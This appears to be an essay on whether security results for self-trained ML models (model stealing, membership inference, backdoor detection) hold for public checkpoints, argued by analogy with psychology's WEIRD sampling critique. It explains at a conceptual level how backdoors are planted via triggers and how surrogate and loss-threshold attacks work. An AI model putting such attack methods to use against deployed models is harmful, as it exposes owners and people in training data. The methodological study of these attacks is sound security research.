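# Do attack and defence results on self-trained models hold for public models? Lessons from convenience samples in psychology

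## Self-trained models, public checkpoints and external validity

Security research on machine learning studies how an attacker can copy a trained model, find out which data went into it or plant hidden behaviour in it, and how the model's owner can prevent or detect this. Researchers usually train their own target model, which is the model that the attack runs against or the defence inspects. People outside the laboratory often download a public checkpoint instead, which is a file with the trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a model that somebody else built. Similarly, psychologists have long run experiments on their own students, and critics have long asked how far the findings hold for other people.

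Suppose researchers train five models and report an attack that succeeds on all of them. Someone who has downloaded a sixth model wants to know whether to worry. The five successes prove that the attack can work, but they don't settle whether it works on the sixth model, or how well, because that model may differ from the five in size, training data, accuracy and much else. How much it is likely to differ depends on how self-trained and public models are produced.

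### How researchers and developers train their models

Researchers usually train a target model on a standard dataset such as CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on 25,000 of these images and held back another 25,000. The model reached 92% accuracy on test images. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a frequent variant in which researchers split the dataset into four equal parts, one to train the target, one to test it, and two to train and test a shadow model. The shadow model is a stand-in that the attacker trains to learn how such a model's outputs differ between data it has seen and data it has not. With this split, the target trains on only a quarter of the data.

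Researchers who train their own target model know which images it learned from, because they split the data themselves. They need this information to score an attack that guesses which images were used in training. Likewise, researchers who plant backdoors know which of their models have one. Training the target also lets researchers change the amount of data, keep everything else fixed and measure the effect on the attack.

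Cost is another reason to experiment on small networks and small datasets. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that training a frontier language model now takes tens of thousands of graphics processors. Even with image models, costs grow quickly because an attack may need many models besides the target. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) introduced by Carlini and colleagues takes 32 to 256 shadow models, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026).

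As a result, researchers attack a narrow set of targets. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. All but two used CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and 20 papers used the same network design, ResNet34. Only seven papers stated whether the target was trained from scratch or from pretrained weights.

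Jebreel and colleagues examined all 61 combinations of attack and dataset in influential papers on membership inference. For 37 of these, they could compare the target model's accuracy on its training data with its accuracy on test data. In 27 the gap exceeded ten percentage points, which indicates marked overfitting. For 50 combinations, they could compare the target's test accuracy with the best known result on the same dataset, and only 12 came within 5% of it. The accuracy comparison puts older papers at a disadvantage because it uses one best figure per dataset, regardless of when the attack was published. The overfitting count does not have this weakness, and part of the overfitting comes from the experimental design. Researchers who reserve half of the data for shadow models train the target on the remainder, and a model trained on less data tends to overfit.

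Developers of public checkpoints usually want high accuracy on the task, so they train on all the data they have and put effort into tuning the learning rate and other settings. Zhang and colleagues, who collected 910 public image classifiers, contrast this with security papers that pick one batch size, one learning rate and one optimiser without trying others. Developers publish the weights so that others can reproduce the result or build on it. Some public models are also used in products. For example, Amazon's SageMaker service has integrated certain models from the sharing platform Hugging Face.

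Public checkpoints often come without the ground truth needed to check an attack or defence, such as which data the model was trained on or whether it has a backdoor. König and colleagues note that developers of language models with downloadable weights commonly don't disclose the mix of training data. Training data is easier to identify for image classifiers, because many standard datasets have a fixed split into training and test images, and careful developers keep to it. Backdoors are harder to rule out because downloaded models come with no certification that they are clean, and Zhang and colleagues had to assume that the models they downloaded were.

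### Model stealing, membership inference and backdoor detection

In model stealing, an attacker tries to copy a target model that they can query but not inspect. The attacker gathers a set of images, records the target's output for each and trains a new model, the surrogate, on these pairs. For a test image x with true class y, f(x) is the target's output and g(x) is the surrogate's. Attack accuracy is the share of test images for which g(x) = y. Attack agreement, which Oliynyk and colleagues call fidelity, is the share for which g(x) = f(x). The two measures can differ. If the target classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and the surrogate gives the same output as the target on 74 of those and on 16 of the 20 that the target misclassifies, agreement is 90% but accuracy may be as low as 74%.

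Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The simplest attack uses the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the right answer. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker guesses that a record is a member if its loss is below some threshold. The usual metric is the AUC, which summarises success over all thresholds. It is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

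A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner of an image, and then gives a wrong answer, often one the attacker chose. Some detection methods inspect the model, for instance by searching for an unusually small pattern that pushes every image into the same class. Others screen inputs as they arrive. A useful detector has to catch backdoors without flagging clean models. Its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, and this is the only error that researchers can measure on a collection without any backdoors.

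### Internal and external validity

Whether a result from some models holds for another is a question of what social scientists call external validity. A study has internal validity if the treatment really caused the difference observed in the people studied. External validity is how far the finding holds for other units, treatments, outcomes and settings. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of experimental social scientists, traces the idea of internal validity to a 1957 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell, and the four dimensions of external validity to a later textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. Its classic example of a study whose findings might not generalise is the laboratory experiment on college students. A finding's external validity can only be judged for a specified population and circumstances.

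Machine-learning researchers have begun to borrow these terms. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) collects evidence that results in the field change with the number of datasets, the tuning, the random seed and even the hardware. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists convenience samples, whose members are easy to obtain, and WEIRD samples (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) among the threats to external validity. The subjects in those trials are people who use AI systems, but the same reasoning applies when the subjects are models, and each of the four dimensions has a counterpart.

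*Units.* *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) ran LiRA against models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, as a production model would be. The attack became significantly weaker, and weaker still when the target started from a network pretrained on a large dataset.

The treatment here is the attack, and a result for one version of an attack need not hold for another. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) stole a CIFAR-10 model with 95.54% accuracy. An attacker with a tenth of the target's training images obtained a surrogate with 79.21% accuracy, and one with half of them reached 92.09%.

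Carlini and colleagues found that the simple loss attack on their own CIFAR-10 model guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they set the threshold so strictly that the attack would mislabel only one non-member in a thousand, it identified no members. An attacker who wants to expose particular people needs confident identifications, which an attack with above-chance average accuracy may be unable to make.

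*Settings.* In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues recalculated the results of an early attack that recognised 99% of the members in a CIFAR-100 experiment and mislabelled 3.06% of the non-members. When half of the candidates are members, 97% of its positive calls are correct. In practice members may be far rarer. If p is their share among the candidates, the proportion of correct positive calls is

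p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR is the share of members that the attack recognises and FPR the share of non-members that it mislabels. With p = 0.1 the result is 78%. Neither the model nor the attack has changed.

The owner of the sixth model is mainly unsure about units, because the model differs even if the attack, the score and the circumstances are the same. In practice, these dimensions are not always separate. Zhang and colleagues obtained their public models already trained, so they could not set data aside for shadow models and instead gave the attacker part of the real training set. Comparing their membership results with those from a four-way split therefore means comparing different attackers as well as different models.

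### Models in the place of subjects

In psychology's terms, the model is the subject, the attack or defence is the treatment, and its success is the outcome. Five self-trained targets are therefore a convenience sample of five, however many images are used in the test. An AUC from 50,000 images on one model measures that model precisely but doesn't show how much other models might differ. Even similar models can differ greatly. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested more than 1,000 models with identical architectures and similar training sets. Among models with the same gap between training and test accuracy, the attack's success varied by up to a factor of ten.

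The parallel with psychology is imperfect because an effect in psychology is a difference between conditions, for example how many more words people recall after a treatment than without it. Attack success is usually a score with no control condition. Shafran and colleagues added a control for model stealing. They trained one surrogate on the target's answers and another on the same images with their true labels, and the two did almost equally well. The stolen copy's high accuracy therefore came mostly from the images, which the attacker already had, and hardly at all from access to the target. Membership inference is less exposed to this problem because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on any model, which serves as a baseline.

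Researchers can still legitimately generalise a level, provided that they say what it is meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this case for attacks on generative AI systems by analogy with a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years and 40% of those on standard care do, doctors are interested in these figures as estimates for a wider group of patients. An attack success rate also estimates a quantity in a population. Chouldechova and colleagues have in mind a population of harmful requests to one system, whereas the owner of the sixth model is interested in a population of models.

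A difference between two conditions can transfer to a new sample even when the levels do not. Students may recall more words than other adults yet gain just as much from the treatment, in which case a student sample would misstate how many words adults recall but correctly estimate the treatment effect. A single attack score is a level, so any property of a model that raises or lowers it hinders transfer. When applied to models, "effect" means this score on one model unless the claim compares methods. A finding that one attack beats another on the same targets can hold on public models even if both scores fall. That finding fails if some property of the public models, such as lower overfitting, lowers the better attack's score more.

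## The WEIRD critique of psychology and the evidence for and against it

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, made the best-known criticism of psychology's convenience samples. They coined the acronym WEIRD for the people whom psychologists mostly study, and they reviewed experiments that researchers had repeated in several societies. Their argument has three premises:

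1. Samples are narrow. Psychologists draw nearly all their subjects from WEIRD societies, and many of these subjects are students.
2. People vary. The same experiment gives substantially different results in different populations.
3. WEIRD subjects are often outliers. Where populations differ, WEIRD subjects tend to lie near one end of the range.

They conclude that psychologists who have studied only WEIRD subjects lack support for claims about humans in general.

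When a result varies between populations, a researcher who has only WEIRD data can't tell how far it holds elsewhere, whether or not WEIRD subjects are outliers. The WEIRD result may happen to be close to the human average. But if WEIRD subjects are outliers, it is probably wrong as a description of the typical person, and wrong in a particular direction. A narrow sample need not be an extreme one. For example, someone who measured only people of average height would still get a correct figure for average height.

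Henrich and colleagues reviewed only phenomena that researchers had largely assumed to be universal. They left out personality traits and values, for example, because people already expect those to differ between populations. They expect a full accounting to reveal many universals, but they argue that data from WEIRD subjects alone can't show which findings are universal.

### How narrow the samples are

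The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett analysed the samples in leading journals of six sub-disciplines of psychology from 2003 to 2007. According to Henrich and colleagues, he found that 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 67% of the American samples consisted only of undergraduates on psychology courses, as did 80% of the samples from other countries. Henrich and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

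*The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2020) repeated Arnett's count for 3,447 articles that the same six journals published between 2014 and 2018. The American share had fallen to a little over 60%, mainly because more samples came from other English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where most people live, supplied only 4–5%. These are shares of samples, so a study of 50 people counts as much as a study of 5,000.

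More recent counts cover other journals. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 samples published in five British journals between 2021 and 2023. Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together accounted for 8.7%. This isn't directly comparable with the 4–5% above, because both the regions and the journals differ. Undark's *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?* reports that, in an analysis of *Psychological Science*, 94% of the studies that stated their subjects' nationality used only WEIRD samples.

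Researchers who look beyond the West often go to East Asia, which has the universities and equipment to support them, so it is in effect a second convenience sample. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, which analysed nearly 1.5 million scientific abstracts, describes this focus as a new bias, because researchers then draw conclusions about non-WEIRD cultures in general from Confucian societies.

All these counts measure how narrow samples are by nationality, and some also by student status. That narrowness matters for a given experiment only if its result varies with nationality or schooling, which the counts don't measure.

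Security research is similarly narrow if the models it tests cover only a small part of the range of public checkpoints. Research on model stealing looks narrow, since nearly all of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used one of three small datasets. But a narrow range of datasets, like a narrow range of nationalities in psychology, matters only if it affects the results. For model stealing, this means that the attack's success must depend on the dataset or on something that goes with it, such as the size of the model.

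### Two experiments in many societies

The Müller-Lyer illusion has two lines of equal length with arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other. To many people, the line with the inward-pointing heads looks longer. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits organised a test of the illusion in 16 societies, 14 of them small-scale. The experimenters varied the lengths of the lines and estimated the strength of the illusion as the percentage by which the line that looks shorter had to exceed the other before people judged them equal.

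Henrich and colleagues report that, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal. This was the largest difference of any group, followed by that of Europeans in Johannesburg. The difference was indistinguishable from zero among the San, foragers in the Kalahari, and in one other population. Segall and colleagues suggested that people who grow up among carpentered corners learn to read the angles at the ends of the lines as cues to depth. Testing another thousand American students would have made the estimate for American students more precise, but it would not have revealed that the San barely see the illusion.

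The other experiment is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of real money and offers part of it to an anonymous second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. They play only once, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. In industrialised societies, where most players were students, proposers typically offered 40–50% of the sum, and responders often refused offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s some researchers took these results as evidence of evolved motives that all humans share.

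Henrich and other researchers then ran the game in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and subsistence farmers, in two rounds of fieldwork with thousands of subjects. In some of the smallest societies, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them. The second round covered 15 societies, including a sample of non-student American adults, and also used the dictator game, in which the second player can't refuse. The Americans gave nearly twice as much in this game as the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, or the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Average offers were higher in societies more integrated into markets and in those that took part in a world religion, and larger communities punished low offers more.

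In almost half of the societies studied, responders also became more likely to refuse as offers grew too generous, a pattern not seen in undergraduates. Researchers who sampled only students would therefore have missed this behaviour, as well as misjudged the average offer.

Some other findings were similar across populations. The project that tested the Müller-Lyer illusion also tested a perspective-drawing illusion, to which people in different societies were about equally susceptible. Nobody could have told from American data alone that the Müller-Lyer illusion varied greatly between societies and the perspective-drawing illusion hardly at all. People also recognise basic facial expressions similarly across cultures. Henrich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which factors shared across cultures accounted for 58% of the variance in recognising emotions, and culture-specific factors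 for 9%.

### Whether the experiments are odd

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, accept the general recommendations of Henrich and colleagues but question what the economic games measure. Outside a laboratory, people rarely receive free money to divide with someone they know nothing about, so players have to decide for themselves whose money it is and whether the other person has any right to it. Their answers may vary between societies.

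Baumard and Sperber compare the Lamalera, who made very generous offers, with the Tsimane and the Machiguenga, who made very low ones. The Lamalera hunt collectively and may regard the money as joint property, while the Tsimane and the Machiguenga farm alone and may regard it as their own. All three groups could then have the same sense of fairness but interpret the situation differently. To test this, Baumard and Sperber propose telling the players where the money came from and how they are related to each other, then seeing whether the groups still differ.

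Experiments that supply such context give the idea some support, since players respond to property rights and past contributions. Baumard and Sperber suggest that Westerners, who are used to living among strangers, may feel no particular duty to share with an anonymous partner. This suggestion fits the data less well, because it would predict low offers from Americans, whose offers were among the highest.

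How much this objection matters depends on the claim. The claim that people offer about half is false of many societies, whatever the reason, but people could still share a sense of fairness, because the offers may differ only because players understand the game differently. In *Psychology's Weird Problems*, Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs take the WEIRD critique further, arguing that it applies to psychology's theories and methods as well as its participants, so more diverse samples would solve only part of the problem.

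The same procedure can amount to a different attack on a different model, even though models don't interpret an experiment. For example, Zhang and colleagues had to give the attacker real training data for the attacks on public checkpoints. A gap in scores between public and self-trained models counts as variation between models only if it remains when the attacker has the same information and resources in both cases.

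### Many Labs 2

If results generally vary from one population to another, an experiment repeated in many places should give widely scattered effects. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested this with 28 published findings, mostly from social and cognitive psychology. They recruited 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. The 28 studies were too many for one session, so they split them into two sets of about half an hour each and gave each set to about half of the samples. They used the same online procedure everywhere, apart from translation and local details such as currency, and they fixed their methods after peer review, before collecting data.

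Of the 28 findings, 15 replicated, meaning that they gave an effect in the original direction at the usual significance threshold. The median effect size, which is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of people's responses, fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Many findings failed to replicate in WEIRD samples as well, so the choice of population can't explain most of the failures.

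Security researchers can face the same confusion. A published attack may do badly on public checkpoints because they differ from self-trained models, but it may do equally badly on newly trained models of the original kind. Researchers can check this by repeating the original experiment first.

Klein and colleagues then found that differences between the 28 findings accounted for 78.2% of the variation in effect sizes, while differences between samples accounted for 0.4%. The second figure captures only the tendency of some samples to show larger or smaller effects across the findings in general. Suppose that one finding is stronger in Poland than in India and another is weaker by the same amount. The two differences would cancel in the samples' averages and be counted in the remaining 21%, together with sampling error.

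For that reason, analysing each finding separately is more informative. Klein and colleagues estimated how much the true effect varied between samples after allowing for sampling error. The standard deviation of the true effect was near zero for 19 of the 28 findings, around 0.10 for eight others, and 0.24 for a study of whether people associate the north of a city with wealth, where the answer depends on where the rich live locally. In a separate significance test, 11 findings varied more than chance would explain, and eight of these were among the ten with the largest effects. Effects that are close to zero everywhere can't vary much, so the many failed replications make the whole collection look more uniform.

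Klein and colleagues also scored each sample's country on the five components of WEIRD and split the samples at the average score into WEIRD and less WEIRD groups. After correction for multiple tests, the two groups differed significantly on three findings, which concerned the north of a city, whether people regard side effects as intentional, and formal versus intuitive reasoning. At the time, psychologists had little other direct evidence on how much samples matter, apart from an earlier Many Labs project and a few efforts such as Alexander Coppock's replications of survey experiments.

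Most of these findings are differences between two conditions, whereas offers in the ultimatum game are levels measured in a single condition. Many Labs 2 therefore doesn't show that levels, such as a single attack score, are stable across populations. The closest counterpart to Many Labs 2 in security research would be a comparison of two attacks on the same models. Differences aren't always stable either. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a difference between two perceived lengths, and it varied across populations from a fifth of the line's length to nothing.

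### What the samples in Many Labs 2 could show

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that Many Labs 2 had little chance of finding cultural differences. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan are among the eight authors, so the reply partly defends their own thesis. It is about the comparison of WEIRD and less WEIRD samples, which Klein and colleagues had labelled exploratory but mentioned in their abstract. Of 403 papers that cited Many Labs 2, 50 did so in connection with culture or WEIRD samples.

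Part of their objection is that the participants were culturally similar. Americans made up 39% of them, and participants were recruited at universities or through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used answers to the World Values Survey to measure the cultural distance between countries. On this scale, Germany is 0.069 from the United States, and the most distant countries are about 0.3 away. The average sample in Many Labs 2 was 0.055 from the United States, and 91% of samples were closer than 0.15. These distances may overstate how different the participants were, since students in a distant country are likely to be richer and better educated than most of its people.

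The division into two groups was also crude. It put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden, but nearby Uruguay in the other. Klein and colleagues classified participants by the country where they took the test, although 61% of those in the United Arab Emirates and 45% of those in Canada were migrants.

To find out what the design could have detected, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated studies in which they set the influence of culture themselves. In country i, the true effect was

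d_i = d_US × (1 − s × c_i / c_max),

where d_US is the effect in the United States, c_i the country's cultural distance from the United States, c_max the largest such distance, and s the strength of cultural influence. If s = 0, the effect is the same everywhere. If s = 1, it disappears in the most distant country. With d_US = 0.35 and s = 1, a country at a third of the maximum distance has an effect of 0.23. That is hard to tell from 0.35 in a sample of 100 people, where an estimate is typically off by about 0.2.

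They ran 1,000 simulated studies at each of three strengths of cultural influence (s), with 60 samples per study and countries drawn in proportion to their share in Many Labs 2. Comparing WEIRD with less WEIRD samples detected the cultural influence in 28% of studies when s = 1 and 4% when s = 0.5. A design like this would usually miss a difference even if the effect vanished in the most distant country.

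Schimmelpfennig and colleagues go further and suggest that the results of Many Labs 2 are more consistent with strong variation than with little. The evidence for this is weaker. The 28% figure applies to an effect of 0.35, and the test has more power for larger effects. Eight of the 28 findings had effects above 0.75, and WEIRD and less WEIRD samples differed significantly on two of those eight. The lack of a significant difference on the other six is some evidence against strong variation in large effects, at least among the kinds of people who took part.

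Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also reanalysed the original data using cultural distance instead of the two-way split. The conclusions barely changed, which they attribute to the same lack of statistical power. The reanalysis was still limited to the populations in the original sample. The results of Many Labs 2 are compatible with the large differences that Henrich and colleagues report, because those differences came from comparisons with foragers and subsistence farmers, whereas Many Labs 2 compared mostly students with other students.

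For models, the premise about variation holds only if an attack's success differs among public checkpoints by more than measurement error and depends on properties that differ between public and self-trained models. Attack success varied by up to a factor of ten among the models with identical architectures described earlier, but that result doesn't show whether public checkpoints differ systematically from self-trained ones. Pooling CIFAR-10 models from a hundred laboratories wouldn't settle the matter either. Like the universities in Many Labs 2, these models would be numerous but much alike, so stable results among them would show little about other kinds of models.

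### Whether WEIRD subjects are outliers

In both experiments, Americans were near one end of the range. American undergraduates were more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than every other group. American adults made the highest average offer in the dictator game and the second highest in the ultimatum game, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. Henrich and colleagues also used the refusals in each society to work out which offer would earn a proposer the most. For the Americans and the Sursurunga, that offer was five times as high as in 70% of the other societies. The reviewers found Westerners at one end of the range in several other domains too, including spatial reasoning and ideas about the self.

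The review covers only domains for which comparative studies existed, and these are not a random sample of psychological phenomena. Researchers may be more inclined to run an experiment abroad when they expect a difference. The review therefore supports the claim that WEIRD samples are often outliers in the domains it covers, but it doesn't show how common this is across all psychological findings.

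Researchers also need more than two populations to identify an outlier. Henrich and colleagues cite a study in which people in industrialised societies avoided risk in gambles with money while people in small-scale societies sought it. They point out that nobody can tell from so few samples which group is unusual. Similarly, a gap between one set of self-trained models and one set of public checkpoints shows that the two differ, but researchers need a wider collection of models to tell which is typical.

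An extreme sample can also lead researchers to the wrong theory. In 2000 Nowak, Page and Sigmund modelled how behaviour in the ultimatum game might have evolved. Their simplest model failed to reproduce the offers that students make, but the results matched once they added reputation, which let players learn how their partners had behaved before. Henrich and colleagues observe that if all the data had come from the Tsimane, the simple model would have fitted and nobody would have seen a need for reputation. They consider the Tsimane about as unrepresentative as Americans, but at the opposite end of the range.

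The corresponding claim about models is that self-trained targets are near one extreme in whatever property determines how well an attack works. For membership inference, the obvious candidate is overfitting, because many published targets are much more accurate on training data than on test data. If public checkpoints overfit less, the published attack scores are too high for them. The claim has to be shown separately for each attack, because a model that overfits to an extreme degree may be ordinary in the properties that make it easy to copy.

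### When a narrow sample is enough

Henrich and colleagues say that researchers can safely generalise from a narrow sample to the species in two situations. In the first, researchers have good empirical reasons to believe that the phenomenon varies little across diverse populations. In the second, the sample comes from near the centre of the human distribution, so the result is at least close to typical. Statisticians have stated formal versions of both conditions.

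Researchers need data from other populations to know whether a phenomenon varies little or where the centre is, because the narrow sample alone cannot show either. Evidence about a similar phenomenon is of limited help, as the two visual illusions show.

A sample near the centre of the population also supports only claims about the average. Suppose a membership inference attack has an AUC of 0.5 on half of all public checkpoints and 0.9 on the other half. An AUC of 0.7 on a self-trained model would equal the average but match none of the public checkpoints. That might be good enough for estimating the total risk across a sharing platform, but it would mislead the owner of any particular checkpoint.

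Low variation is the more useful ground for such an owner, and it may hold for a group larger than the sample but smaller than the whole population. In a well-known experiment, students at the University of Zurich could contribute to a common pot that benefited everyone. Cooperation declined over time, but it rose once players could pay to punish those who gave little. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter repeated the experiment with undergraduates in a range of industrialised societies. In about half of the samples, many players punished people who had contributed more than they had, which cancelled the gain in cooperation. The Zurich result did hold in the United States, Britain, Australia and a Chinese sample, so it supports a claim about those populations, although it does not hold for humans in general.

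The full WEIRD criticism applies to a security paper only if the paper makes claims about models beyond those it tested without evidence that its results apply to them. A paper that claims only that an attack can succeed needs one genuine success, and the target model need not be typical. If the paper claims that the attack threatens the models people download, it needs evidence that the attack's success varies little among them or, if the claim is about the average, that the self-trained targets lie near the middle of the range.

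## Stating the claim and describing the population of public models

Researchers who want to know whether a result holds for public checkpoints first have to say what the result is. One set of attack scores can support several claims, and some of these depend on the choice of target models much more than others. Suppose researchers run two membership inference attacks, A and B, on the same five models and obtain these invented AUCs:

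| Target model | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.66 |

They could then make any of the following claims about attack A:

- It can work, because it reached 0.95 on model 5.
- Its average AUC is 0.67.
- It exceeds 0.9 on one model in five.
- In the worst case for a model's owner, its AUC is 0.95.
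- It is better than attack B.

The last claim is true of the averages, but attack B scores higher on four of the five models. An attacker who can pick the most vulnerable target would prefer A, while one who has to attack a particular model would probably do better with B. The comparison also depends on how common models like model 5 are, because without that model B would have the higher average, 0.64 to 0.60.

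To estimate an average for public checkpoints, researchers need a sample with the same mix of models as the population, or a correction for the difference. To estimate the share of models above a threshold, they also need to know how the scores are spread. An average of 0.67 could come from five models that all score 0.67, with none above 0.9.

Worst-case claims are even harder to support, because the highest score in a sample is only a lower bound on the worst case. Even random sampling helps little. If 1% of public checkpoints are highly vulnerable, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of missing all of them. Researchers studying the worst case do better to search for vulnerable models deliberately, for example by testing the ones that overfit most.

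### What one success proves

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook published *In defense of external invalidity*, a reply to the complaint that laboratory studies fail to generalise because their samples are biased or their settings artificial. He argued that researchers often don't intend to generalise in this way. An artificial finding can be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does". One genuine success is enough to support a claim of this kind, so the sample doesn't have to be representative.

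Mook also pointed out that researchers may use the laboratory to test what a theory predicts will happen there. Suppose a theory holds that models reveal their training data because they overfit. It predicts that a membership inference attack will become stronger when researchers train the same network on less data. Self-trained models are well suited to testing this, and a failed prediction would count against the theory even if nobody downloads such models. Mook added that an artificial sample or setting sometimes even strengthens a generalisation. Success against a target designed to be unusually hard to attack gives more reason to expect success elsewhere than success against an easy target.

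However, a successful attack on a self-trained model proves only that some model is vulnerable. To show that at least one public checkpoint is vulnerable, researchers need to attack one successfully, though it need not be a typical one.

Failures are also less informative than successes. Kennedy and Gelman note in *Know your population and know your model* that when an effect varies between people, a study may find nothing even though the effect exists in some groups outside the sample. Similarly, an attack that fails on five self-trained models may work on a sixth. The reverse is true of claims that something never happens. If the claim is that a backdoor detector never flags clean models, one flagged clean model disproves it, but passing five clean models doesn't prove it.

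Researchers may also prove that something can happen and then write as if they had shown how much it matters. Inbar's *Unjustified Generalization* (2020) discusses research on stereotype threat, the idea that people from a negatively stereotyped group do worse on a test because they are anxious about confirming the stereotype. Hundreds of laboratory experiments supported the idea, and leading researchers told the US Supreme Court that standardised test scores often underestimate the ability of some minority students. Inbar argues that even a large and perfectly replicable laboratory effect would disprove only the claim that stereotypes never affect test performance. It wouldn't show how much of the gap in real test scores stereotypes explain. The effect also appeared to shrink as experiments more closely resembled high-stakes tests.

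Inbar accepts existence proofs when the interesting question is whether an effect exists, but observes that people were interested in stereotype threat mostly because of its supposed role in real exams. Much security research is similar, since few people outside the field would care about an attack that worked only on models nobody uses. A paper that opens with the danger to deployed models therefore usually needs more than an existence claim, even if that is all its experiments support.

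### Which models belong to the population

Tipton and Olsen (2022), in *Enhancing the Generalizability of Impact Studies in Education*, advise researchers who test teaching programmes in schools to name the target population first, as the most important step towards a result that generalises. Researchers should then build a population frame, a list of all the schools in the population with data on any property that might change the programme's effect. If they are unsure whether a property matters, they should include it, even if an earlier study found no significant influence, because such studies are often too small to detect one.

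A sampling frame for public checkpoints could start from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found 2,669,509 public repositories (folders for a model's weights and documentation) there on 28 February 2026. They wanted to know what makes models popular, so they dropped repositories less than about six months old, which left 1,935,844. Of these, 967,002 had at least 300 MiB of files, and 66,909 of those also had at least two likes from users, or 2.5% of the original total.

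These filters suited their question but would not suit every study. Wu and colleagues set the size limit because small repositories often contained no model files. But a ResNet-18, a small image network common in security research, has about 12 million parameters and takes up less than 50 MB in the usual format, so a security researcher who reused the list would lose most public models of this kind. Two researchers can both write about "models on Hugging Face" and mean populations that differ fortyfold in size and also differ in composition.

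Many repositories are also variants of one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how developers had derived models on Hugging Face from earlier ones. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 descendants. Developers made 18 of these directly from Granite 3.1, five by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) and 13 by quantising it (storing its weights less precisely to save memory). An attack that succeeds on all 147 members of this family provides much less evidence about public models in general than one that succeeds on 147 unrelated models. A claim about membership inference also has to specify which training data it covers, because a fine-tuned model has been trained on both the base model's data and the fine-tuning data.

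The population of public image classifiers is much smaller. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, found 17,011 models with the image classification tag on Hugging Face. They downloaded vision models, most of them presumably classifiers, until they had 2,200 that loaded and ran through their software. Judging by their names, 42% of these were transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, 21.8% were convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNets, and another 5% combined the two. The other 31.4% couldn't be classified by name. About half of the models appeared to be trained on versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other half had no information about their training data.

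Researchers can fill some gaps in a sampling frame by loading a model and reading off its architecture and size. But they can't compute its overfitting level without knowing which data it was trained on, so the property that seems to matter most for membership inference is among the hardest to establish. It is also becoming harder to establish for the models people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. The average size of downloaded models had also grown seventeenfold since 2020. Because the population changes this much, a claim about public models needs to state the date it applies to.

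Hugging Face isn't a complete list of public models either. Developers also publish weights on GitHub, on the data science site Kaggle and in software libraries. A sampling frame built from Hugging Face would be the wrong one for a claim about models in one of those places.

### Counting models or downloads

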